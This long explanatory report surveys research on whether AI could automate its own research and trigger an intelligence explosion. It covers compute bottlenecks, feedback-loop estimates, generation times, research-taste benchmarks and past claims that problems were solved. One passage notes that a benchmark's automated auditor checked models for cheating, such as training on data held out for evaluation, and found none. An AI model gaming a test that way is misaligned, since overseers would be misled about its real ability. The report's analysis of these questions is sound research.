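Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labor and compute replace each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If a company can easily replace people with compute, it should then use far more compute per person.

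The result is an elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). A value of 2 would mean that a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads companies to use about 2 percent more compute per researcher. A shortage of compute puts a ceiling on progress only if σ is below 1. Whitfill and Wu's first calculation gave 2.58, so a shortage wouldn't stop an explosion.

Their second calculation counted experiments instead of raw compute. It assumed that researchers need to test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones, which have grown enormously. Each such experiment has therefore become more expensive relative to a researcher, even though each unit of compute has become cheaper. Companies paid for these experiments anyway, which suggests that extra researchers couldn't replace them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but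 this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Data from the same companies is thus evidence for or against a runaway loop, depending on how large an experiment has to be. The data can't settle this, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at each company and assumed that it was always a third of training compute. That assumption makes the number of large experiments a company could run constant, which is a serious problem for a calculation about how companies choose that number. The first result isn't secure either. When they calculated compute prices differently, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is just low enough to count against a runaway loop.

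### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson had already answered much of the case for a compute bottleneck in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He argues that estimates from the rest of the economy are weak evidence about AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter or faster. The median guess among eight surveyed AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as their company's best. The sample is small and the answers are guesses, but they fit the common view that a few people choose most of the experiments worth running.

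Davidson's most important argument is that compute is needed only for experiments, and better software lets each experiment use less compute. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability. The number of experiments can then grow along with research labor, which removes the limit on progress.

This works if researchers can keep learning from models of the same ability, but not if they have to experiment near the frontier, because the efficiency gain also makes the frontier model more capable and every experiment has to match it. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world has enough chips to run has fallen over the past ten years, since the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. If progress depended on such experiments, it should have slowed down. This is good evidence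 against the extreme version of the bottleneck, in which labor can't replace large experiments at all. Lourie and colleagues' success with small, well-tuned models is further evidence against it. But companies also hired many more researchers during those ten years, which may have partly made up for the decline in experiments.

Davidson also finds the ceilings implied by the economic estimates implausibly low. With unlimited brilliant researchers, a company could improve every part of its software, design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. He thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible and doubts one below 30, which puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. His view is an informed intuition, and he acknowledges that a skeptic could accept a low ceiling.

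Davidson concludes that compute probably wouldn't hold back the early stages of an explosion. But the two ends of his preferred range give different results fairly early. With a thousand times as much labor, research is 10 times as fast at one end and 32 times as fast at the other.

Even Davidson, a leading defender of the software explosion, gives only a 10 to 40 percent overall chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year. At sixfold growth a year, that increase would take more than six years. His estimate isn't directly comparable to Erdil's, because Davidson asked whether this is possible at all, while Erdil was forecasting the next three years.

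### Why more copies may not be enough

Most of these models treat AI as a quantity of labor, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this would mean enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks.

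An explosion requires AI efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people delay the rest. Improving capability alone spreads a fixed amount of AI labor over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli's formula for the first problem shows how much the last tasks matter. Even with unlimited AI labor, research can speed up by at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

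where α is the share of tasks AI can do and σ now measures how well one task can replace another. Tadepalli's baseline for σ is 0.61. If AI could do 26 percent of the tasks, the share of R&D work that Anthropic reported for August 2026, the limit would be about 2.2 times the speed of people alone. At 90 percent it would be about 370 times.

To estimate how quickly α is rising, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons with the lengths of METR's tasks, and finds that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. The capability requirement then looks easy to meet, since the central value is 3.45 and only 1 is needed. The efficiency requirement, which is the same as the ordinary condition on r, is barely met at 1.07. However, Tadepalli's capability estimate assumes that AI research has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's test set,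 and that a long time horizon on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks.

When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of cases. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out compute for experiments, and including it could make an explosion less likely. The model also assumes that people will always do a few tasks, and it gives no special role to superhuman judgment about what to try. Changing either assumption could make an explosion more likely. A more reliable finding is that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 percent of cases. In this model, the cost of running AI matters more than what it will be able to do, which people who argue for a rapid take-off usually emphasize.

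### How close the present loop is

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the existing loop is strong enough to sustain itself. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score like the one in METR's assessment. Suppose a new model scores one point higher than the last and makes research 10 percent more productive. If r is 1, software eventually becomes about 10 percent more efficient. Epoch AI's data imply that this efficiency gain adds about 0.65 points on the index. Each round then produces a smaller gain than the last, and the process fades. A one-point gain would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent to produce another full point.

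They compare this with Anthropic's experience. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that gain is 9 percent per point, well below 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, and that the gain for research as a whole is smaller still because labor is only one of its inputs.

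Naam's much lower estimate uses the same model. Some of the difference could come from the productivity figures. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If researchers had gained that much over the 16 points, the loop would need to be 3.5 to 7 times stronger, which is much closer to Naam's range.

But the result is just as sensitive in the other direction. Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1 because software efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling every year. Using Ho and Whitfill's value of 1.89 for language models lowers the threshold from 15 percent to about 8, so a loop with returns of 9 percent would already sustain itself. The calculation shows what would have to be true, but it can't establish that the loop is too weak.

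The loop is also getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to bring larger gains as models improve, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Naam wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in pace, mostly because of AI, is strong evidence against that. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio 2026) points out that Anthropic, which supplied the evidence, was about to go public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Even if METR is right, the feedback loop may still be too weak to sustain itself. A doubling of research effort over 16 index points would be about 4 percent per point. If the doubling all happened within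 the last four or five points, it would be about 15 percent per point, which is right at the threshold for the loop to sustain itself.

A loop can also pass the threshold for a while and then stall. Suppose two processes each account for half the compute needed to train a model, and AI keeps reducing the compute needed for one of them. Progress looks rapid at first, but the total compute can never fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think such spurts are likely, because AI will be better at improving some parts of training than others. A few months of acceleration would therefore be weak evidence about how far it would go.

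### The argument from scarce data

Better algorithms and more researchers don't by themselves provide more to learn from. An AI system can generate unlimited programming exercises and check its answers by running the code, but it can't learn how a new medicine affects patients over five years without waiting five years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that training data lack much of what people know but don't put into words, and that performance may level off in fields where nobody can score the answers automatically. An otherwise very intelligent system could then lack important skills.

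Researchers disagree about how much this slows AI research itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If so, a company with fixed data would lose much of its usual source of improvement. Some past gains, such as those from filtering bad text out of the training set, are also hard to repeat. But they also cite research suggesting that better algorithms mostly let models learn more from the same data, which would make a data shortage less serious. AI systems could also build many of the exercises used in reinforcement learning.

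The argument from data is much stronger for the wider world, where computers can check fewer of the results. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow fields such as software, games and mathematics than in AI's general abilities. Take-off could be sudden in those fields while general abilities improve gradually. But this gap might not last, because a system that was excellent at narrow research might discover how to learn from very few examples. The data shortage would then be a problem that a missing idea had solved, and progress would suddenly become faster.

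### How long each round takes

With r at 1.5, the formula gives infinite growth after 20 months. Nobody expects that to literally happen. Toby Ord points out that the formula treats improvement as continuous, but each round of the loop takes time, which he calls the generation time, because researchers have to design and train a better system before they can use it.

If each round of improvement took half as long as the last, as in Good's loop, improvement could be unlimited by a fixed date. But if no round can be shorter than, say, a month, at most 48 fit into four years, and growth stays finite however large each improvement is. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the length of a round can get close to zero. Designing a better way to pre-train a model takes months. An AI system can revise the software around a model in seconds, but that alone probably wouldn't improve the system very much.

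The example with r at 1.5 reaches this limit early. Once progress is ten times faster, software doubles every two weeks, which is too fast if every important improvement requires months of training. An automated company would have to get most of its gains from quicker methods or shorten training drastically.

But a minimum generation time doesn't guarantee gradual progress. If each round makes software 50 percent better, one round a month improves it about 130-fold in a year, and one round a week improves it more than a billionfold. Growth can even keep accelerating with a fixed generation time if each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last. Ord expects progress to speed up as AI replaces people, settle at a faster steady rate, and level off when it reaches some limit. Whether this is gradual depends on how long each round takes and how high the limit is.

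Another, slower loop needs no software explosion. Better AI earns more money, which buys more chips, which train better AI. Cunningham and colleagues note that this is already happening at individual companies, and that the world's total AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months. It is therefore reasonable to assume fixed compute over a few months, but not over five years. This loop has its own bottlenecks, including electricity, investors' money and public opposition. Developers canceled at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local resistance.

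### Measurements that would settle the question

Better data on efficiency would do the most to narrow the range for r. Tadepalli calculates that knowing how fast AI is becoming cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance would remove 45 percent of the model's uncertainty about an explosion, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent. Estimates of how fast this cost is falling differ by a factor of more than ten. AI companies could help by publishing the training compute of their models since 2024 and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI labor. Outsiders have almost no data on spending on AI labor.

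Companies could also run randomized trials, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, to measure how much a more capable model raises research productivity. If some teams used the new model and others its predecessor for several weeks, the difference in their productivity would show how close the gain per index point is to the threshold. Staff surveys can't show this reliably, since people may misjudge how much faster they have become.

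To measure the compute bottleneck, Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to randomly assign teams different amounts of labor and experimental compute. Because that is expensive, they suggest using AI labor instead of people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The manager survey would be the easiest to carry out, but it probably wouldn't settle the dispute. In the CES model with equal weights, doubling the researchers raises the pace by a factor of 1.38 if ρ is −0.4, 1.40 if it is −0.2 and 1.41 if it is 0, and no manager could tell these apart. With a thousand times as much labor, the factors are 4.9, 10 and 32. An informative experiment would therefore keep a team's experimental compute fixed and increase its AI labor by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Nobody could have done this with human researchers,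 but AI companies can now try it on at least some kinds of research.

Finally, Ord proposes that leading companies report their generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning. These figures would show whether automation is shortening the whole cycle or only the parts between long training runs. Companies could probably publish them without revealing their methods.

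## Whether AI can improve deep learning without understanding it

Formulas for the self-improvement loop are based on the assumption that more research effort produces more progress. That has been true of human researchers working mostly by trial and error. Whether it will be true of AI systems depends on which parts of research they are good at. This is the biggest disagreement between people who expect a take-off in 2027 and people who don't.

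Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November 13, he had changed his mind, and wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI was at most a couple of years, and possibly only a couple of months, from matching the best human AI researchers.

### Mathematics as a preview

The speed of progress in mathematics moved Patel most. Two years earlier, he had asked Anthropic's chief executive why language models, which know something about almost every field, never combined ideas from different fields to discover anything. In mathematics, models now make such discoveries constantly. Patel points to hundreds of important results on problems that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had worked on for decades.

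One of them is OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a million-dollar prize. In *Noam Brown* (2026), an interview with an OpenAI researcher, Patel says that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and used 130 billion tokens. He reckons this equals 4,000 years of full-time thinking by one person. Yet by Chan and colleagues' estimate of OpenAI's capacity, it is only about a third of one percent of the tokens the company could generate in 88 hours.

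These successes are mostly on mathematical problems whose answers can be checked, such as finding a proof or a counterexample. Patel accepts that AI hasn't shown it can ask profound questions or found new fields. But it solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and he thinks AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians settle conjectures largely to understand something, so a list of settled conjectures is worth little to them by itself. AI companies want recipes that make training cheaper or models smarter, not theory for its own sake, and fifteen years of progress have required little theory. Patel thinks that working through thousands of plausible ideas and keeping whatever helps would be very good AI research, even though it would be poor mathematics.

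This kind of search needs a verifiable proxy, a stand-in for the progress researchers want that a computer can measure automatically. The obvious example is a model's loss on text it has never seen. In an older interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas said that models do well when they have a good feedback loop and struggle when they don't.

The comparison with mathematics leaves out how much compute a failed attempt uses. Testing a bad idea in deep learning usually takes a training run, while a bad line of proof wastes some tokens. And unlike a correct proof, which stays correct, a successful training trick may not work on a larger network.

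### Inventing the transformer two years early

Patel gives the transformer as an example of what such a search could find. Douglas has told him how somebody could have invented it two years before its publication in 2017.

The leading language networks of that time were recurrent. They read a text one word at a time and carried forward a running summary, so information from early words tended to fade, and a computer had to finish each word before starting the next. Attention gets around this. At each word, the network scores how relevant the other words are, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of what those words contain. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation network in 2014. Many researchers then saw that it could carry information across long texts and let more of the training run in parallel.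 The transformer uses attention without recurrence.

"Attention Is All You Need" tested a model built on attention, using little computing power and an automatic score. The smaller version trained for 12 hours on eight graphics processors. The larger one took three and a half days and beat the best earlier English-to-German systems on a standard measure that compares machine translations with human ones. Nobody needed a theory of why attention worked, or had to foresee chatbots, to get this result.

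Suppose a company listed 50 published techniques and tried all 19,600 combinations of three. If each test took 12 hours on eight processors, a company with 10,000 processors could finish in about eight days. But Lourie and colleagues had to try up to 256 combinations of settings to judge a small model fairly, and with 256 runs for each combination of techniques, the same search would take five and a half years. Blind search is therefore slightly too slow to be practical, but a researcher who could rule out nine in ten of the combinations in advance would shorten it to about six and a half months.

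Hindsight also makes the search look easier than it was, because anyone listing the techniques after 2017 would know which ones to include. In the middle of 2015, two of the transformer's other components, residual connections and layer normalization, hadn't yet appeared, so an early inventor would have had to find them or do without them. The example still shows that an extremely valuable idea can go unused for some time after most of its parts are public, and AI systems are good at connecting published ideas.

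### Where past improvements came from

The transformer is a single case. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, tried to measure what had driven progress more generally. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public dataset and one published recipe for building and training a model. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets began with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and ended with UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered.

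Patel and Han then trained small models on combinations of recipe and dataset. They ranked the combinations by scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text. With a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data made training 12 times as efficient, and six years of better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Changing both together raised efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, less than the 44 that multiplying the two gains would give.

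This supports Patel's argument. Replying to critics of his essay, Patel says the data improved mainly because people found better ways to filter it and to generate synthetic text, and that machine learning researchers could do this without expertise in other fields. One method is to train a classifier to predict which documents will improve a model. Ryan Greenblatt has noted that automated researchers could test many such improvements directly by training models on different data and comparing them. None of this requires knowing why one document improves a network more than another.

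But the experiment was tiny. By the estimate Byrnes cites, GPT-4 took about two million times as much compute as the largest of these models. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may help small models more, since large models have room for mediocre text and need a lot of text. Filtering also draws on a fixed stock of text, and most of their datasets were selected from the same web crawl.

Many new recipes helped mainly by making large training runs possible, and small models can't show that benefit either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example. The original transformer could in principle read very long texts, but it needed so much memory that the chips were almost idle. A change in 2019 fixed this but made the model somewhat worse, and later changes recovered most of the loss. Engineers can work through problems like these one at a time, and AI systems probably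 can too, but both have to run big models to encounter them.

The study does not cover reinforcement learning, which produced many of the gains of the past two years. The essay *most algorithmic progress is data progress* lists reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards among the few recent algorithmic improvements with a massive effect, but says this method depends vitally on its datasets. That again favors search, provided somebody can build exercises with reliable answers.

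Epoch AI came to a similar view of data by noticing that its own estimates looked too high. Its reviewer's best guess was that software made training about ten times as efficient every year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50. At that pace, DeepSeek-V3 should be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their algorithms aren't very different. Better data could explain part of the gap, and so could distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. But somebody has to train the large model first, so distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities without producing the new ones that an intelligence explosion needs.

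The rest of the gap may come from the scale-dependent inventions that Gundlach and colleagues studied. They compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the most successful kind of recurrent network. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, nearly all of it from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Automated researchers with a fixed number of chips wouldn't get the part of this gain that came from using old ideas at a larger scale.

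The LSTM result depends on extending a straight line across more than six powers of ten, which makes it uncertain. Even if the extrapolation holds, this evidence weakens Patel's argument less than it seems to. The transformer was already well ahead at 10¹⁵ operations, a trivial amount of compute, so a small test would have revealed its lead.

### When small experiments mislead

Other ideas would fail such a test. The numbers below are the factors by which four imaginary improvements multiply training efficiency, so a number below 1 means the idea makes training less efficient.

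| Idea | At 10¹⁸ operations | At 10¹⁹ | At 10²⁰ | At 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| D | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 64 |

A researcher who tested each idea once, at the smallest size, would rank them in exactly the wrong order. Idea A disappoints in a familiar way. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Testing every idea at full size is impractical, because one run at 10²⁵ operations uses as much compute as ten million runs at 10¹⁸.

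The obvious remedy is to test each idea at several sizes and look at the trend. In this example, three sizes are enough to spot idea D, but testing them all takes 111 times as much compute as the smallest test alone. Idea C is harder to spot, because its advantage grows by only a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute, and poor tuning could easily hide that. Lourie and colleagues' work suggests that careful tuning would recover many such trends. An automated company could do that tuning, but it would use up compute, the company's scarcest resource.

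Some ideas show no promise when tried on models below a certain size. Epoch AI suggests that training GPT-2 to reason would have been a waste of time, although the same approach transformed later models. The reason is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce successes the model already produces occasionally. In 64 attempts, a model that solves a problem once in a million tries has about a 0.006 percent chance of succeeding at least once, while a model that solves it once in 20 tries has a 96 percent chance. Someone who tried the method on the weaker model would have seen no improvement and had no trend to extrapolate.

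A theory could help by predicting which ideas will work at a model size nobody has tried, as muP does for learning rates. Without one, AIs doing research are in the same position as human researchers. Unlike researchers in 2019, though, they can start from large models that already exist. A company can test a new kind of reinforcement learning on a finished model without pre-training another, so the problem is worst for ideas that change pre-training itself.

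After studying these effects, Epoch AI's reviewer considered a software intelligence explosion less likely than he had before, but he concluded that the bottleneck wasn't strong enough to rule one out. He put the chance of a roughly 100,000-fold software gain in one year at about 15 percent, near the low end of Davidson's range.

### Choosing what to measure

After reading Patel's essay, Cindy Wu objected on X that even unlimited experiments are useless if the score is wrong. Somebody has to define a metric before AI can optimize it, and Wu thinks that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't game. In this view, Patel skips the hard part by assuming that AI will automate the data.

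Patel answers that good measures exist. One is the loss on unseen text, which is what pre-training improves. For broader abilities, he suggests measuring how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or how fast a model trained on nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that good learning algorithms are general. Researchers built the transformer for translation, but it also predicts text and generates images well. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and those models now help in many other fields. A company could therefore search for improvements on a narrow, checkable task and expect the best ones to work elsewhere.

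The history supports Patel, but his own study weakens his first example. He and Han stopped using loss when they wanted to compare datasets, which they found to be the larger source of progress. The measure they used instead was noisier and narrower. It ranked the Pile, a dataset full of scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, below the much simpler OpenWebText, quite possibly because the benchmarks test ordinary English prose. An automated researcher that trusted this score would have thrown out data that a lawyer or a programmer would want. The broader proxies avoid that mistake, but some of them require training a new model for each measurement.

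It is also uncertain how far skill at checkable tasks extends to other tasks. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel asked three researchers which technical failure would best explain a world without superintelligence in 2036. Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, described systems that excel at everything in a benchmark or training exercise but disappoint outside it. He considers this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some wider improvement. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, said that each new model amazes people for about a month, until they find where its judgment is poor or it can't check its own work. A model that writes far more code than a person still doesn't make that person a hundred times as productive.

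Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at Baseten, suggested instead that the present recipe may be far from the best learner a chip could run. Trial and error usually improves what is already there, so it may not find a much better learner. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Nathan Lambert (2026) similarly expects models to become superhuman at engineering large training runs within a few years, which will make experiments much easier without making the resulting models dramatically different in nature.

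Patel concedes that current systems are worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. But he claims that GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at basically everything, and that automated research could fit as much progress as separates those two into a single year. Lambert could accept that the engineering will go that fast and still doubt that it leads to a system that learns as people do. Nothing measured so far shows which of them is right, because every model in the comparison came out of the same general approach.

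### Questions nobody has asked yet

Patel tries to reverse an objection about mathematics that Toby Ord makes in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*. Ord observes that machines took over calculation and then the manipulation of formulas, and that mathematicians moved on to more interesting work each time. The same may happen with proof. Ord ranks choosing questions and creating new fields above proving things. There are more possible statements that fit on one line of a journal than particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would never reach the interesting ones by going through them all.

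Ord also puts this in terms of information. A yes-or-no question already contains all but one bit of the finished theorem, and the answer supplies the last. Similarly, picking one idea out of a million to test in an experiment takes about 20 bits, and learning whether it works adds at most one.

This limits Patel's reply. A company can give its agents the overall question of how to lower the loss, so they don't need a mathematician's sense of what is worth asking. But they still need to guess which of countless changes might help, and Ord compares choosing mathematical questions to choosing scientific hypotheses. On the other hand, finding a long proof also requires choosing a few promising steps from an enormous number, and AI has become very good at that. Ord says only that there is very little evidence either way about whether AI can ask good questions. He is skeptical about speed in general,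 and told Wiblin in July 2026 that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion.

Many copies of one system may also have the same ideas. The mathematician Daniel Litt reports in *The End of Mathematics* (2026) that three groups produced very similar proofs of a conjecture by Uriel Feige at almost the same time, and that two of them disclosed that AI had found the result. OpenAI and Anthropic have also replicated each other's discoveries. Litt remarks that the models, and the people using them, seem to be solving the same problems. Rival groups duplicate work partly because they keep secrets, whereas copies inside one company could divide the ideas among themselves. But if all the copies consider the same thousand ideas promising, a million copies won't explore much more than a few thousand would.

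Ord's distinction also helps to explain why AI's success in mathematics hasn't yet produced a theory of deep learning. None of the famous AI proofs of 2026 explains why trained networks work. In 2025, GPT-5 Pro did improve a published theorem about gradient descent, although the researchers who published it had by then found a still better version. The theorem concerns losses shaped like a simple bowl, and the losses of real networks don't have that shape. Most of the open problems that Simon and colleagues list aren't conjectures to be proved, and some of the answers would have to begin with a new definition. AI may therefore learn to improve deep learning well before it can explain why deep learning works.

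### Tests of research judgment

Since blind search takes too much compute, the dispute is about whether AI has the taste to choose good experiments. Researchers have begun to test this directly.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models on eight new research problems, on subjects such as selecting training data, pre-training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test described an experiment to a second AI system, which carried it out and reported the results. The model then decided what to try next, but never wrote any code itself. Each attempt could use one high-end graphics processor for at most 40 hours. Twenty-four experts, some recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, worked under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. Together they made at least two attempts at each problem, and the best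 became the standard to beat.

The main measure is how much experimental compute a model needs to match an expert. If an expert reaches some score after 40 hours and a model reaches it after 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. Among the leading models, the multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025. Before that, it doubled every 14 months.

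This is the best direct evidence for Patel's view. It compares a model's average attempt with the best human one, and it scores actual results. But the final scores, however long they took to reach, have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration. Recent models have quickly become better at reaching an expert's result sooner, but the margin by which they surpass it, which a take-off would eventually depend on, has grown at the old pace.

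The problems also suit AI, because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose ones with quick feedback and clear scores. Forty hours on one processor amounts to roughly 10²⁰ operations, so the test doesn't show whether a model can recognize an idea that works only at large scale. The score did hold up reasonably well against cheating. An automated auditor looked for rule violations, the most common of which was training on data reserved for checking progress, and flagged none of the official submissions from the four leading models.

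When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the chance that improving taste would by itself sustain a runaway loop rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive, and it assumes that taste on eight small problems is the same as taste at a leading company.

TasteVal gives models the problem, so it can't measure how well they choose one. Models are worse at choosing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for AI safety research and kept 92 pairs on which they tended to agree. Claude Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers and 50 percent for guessing. The test measures agreement with people, who may be wrong about which project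 would succeed. But Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar pattern in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Models also have trouble when an experiment goes wrong, as GPT-6's failures on OpenAI's debugging problems showed. This is a serious weakness for a method that relies on trial and error, because an unnoticed bug can make a good idea look bad. TasteVal largely avoids this problem by giving the code to a separate system.

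The remaining tests measure whether a model can predict which experiments will succeed. Even a mediocre forecaster would help a company avoid many failed experiments. Suppose one idea in a hundred works, and a model passes half of the good ideas but only 5 percent of the bad ones. The company would then run about 11 experiments for each success instead of 100, though it would never try half of its good ideas.

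Language models already have some of this ability. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models picked the better of two ideas more often than chance. Training helps, even with small models. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes models with only 8 billion weights that learned to compare research ideas by training on the results of past ones. In *MLE-World* (2026), a model trained on records of earlier programs predicted the results of new ones better than two much larger general models, and at far lower cost.

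The most informative of these experiments is *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), by a team from Amazon and several universities. The team collected more than 2,600 records of experiments that had used over 171,000 processor-hours. Language models ranked new experiments more accurately when given lessons from past ones. The correlation between the predicted and actual order, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a useless one, rose by 0.27. When the models could choose only a fixed number of experiments, the lessons made the best improvement found 15.8 percent larger, or 11.6 percent larger if they came from a different research setting. Adding lessons could help more than switching to another model or letting the same one reason for longer.

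An experienced engineer's intuition works in much the same way, and a company that ran thousands of automated experiments a day would accumulate such experience far faster than any person could. That experience may be an adequate substitute for theory when an improvement resembles earlier ones, but the company would have few relevant records to learn from if it were looking for a learning algorithm as different from today's as the one Byrnes expects.

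## How often problems declared solved turned out to be solved

We can't yet check the forecast that AI will automate its own research, but we can check many older claims that AI had solved some problem or wouldn't solve it for a long time. Nearly all of these claims were about engineering, and specifically about whether existing methods needed only polish or were nowhere near enough. Hardly any were claims that AI could do the research or that a theory was complete.

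### Self-driving cars

In *Tesla CEO Elon Musk and Nvidia CEO Jen-Hsun Huang declare self-driving cars*, Berman (2015) quotes Musk as saying of self-driving cars, "I view it as a solved problem", at a conference held by the chipmaker Nvidia in March 2015. The headline credits Huang with the same claim, but Berman quotes him only as saying that the "big bang" of self-driving cars was about to happen. In Fortune's (2015) report of the conversation, Musk "almost" viewed the problem as solved and added, "We know what to do, and we'll be there in a few years".

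Musk was talking about engineering. He thought that driving very slowly or on a highway was easy, but that city streets at 10 to 50 miles per hour were tricky because hazards such as children playing are hard to anticipate. Taxis spend most of their time on such streets, so he was calling the problem solved while leaving out much of it. He expected the long delay to come from replacing the world's 2 billion vehicles, because manufacturers build only about 100 million a year.

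Ten years later, in October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, who had led Tesla's self-driving AI from 2017 to 2022, said on a podcast that self-driving cars were still nowhere near done. He said that companies had put very few on the road, and that the empty driver's seat was a little deceptive because staff in remote centers help the cars, though he didn't know exactly how much.

The number of cars has since become a weaker objection. By September 2026, Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo was operating in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, or about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The same data show that Waymo now drives nearly half its miles without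 a passenger. In October, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a ride.

Waymo still expands one area at a time. Fred Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, describes an expansion across five regions in late October. Together, the new areas would fit into a square 16 miles on each side. More than eleven years after Musk called the problem solved, engineers have solved it well enough to run a large business in places Waymo selects, but the business doesn't yet offer the car he promised, which people could tell to go anywhere.

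### Go programs that lose to bad players

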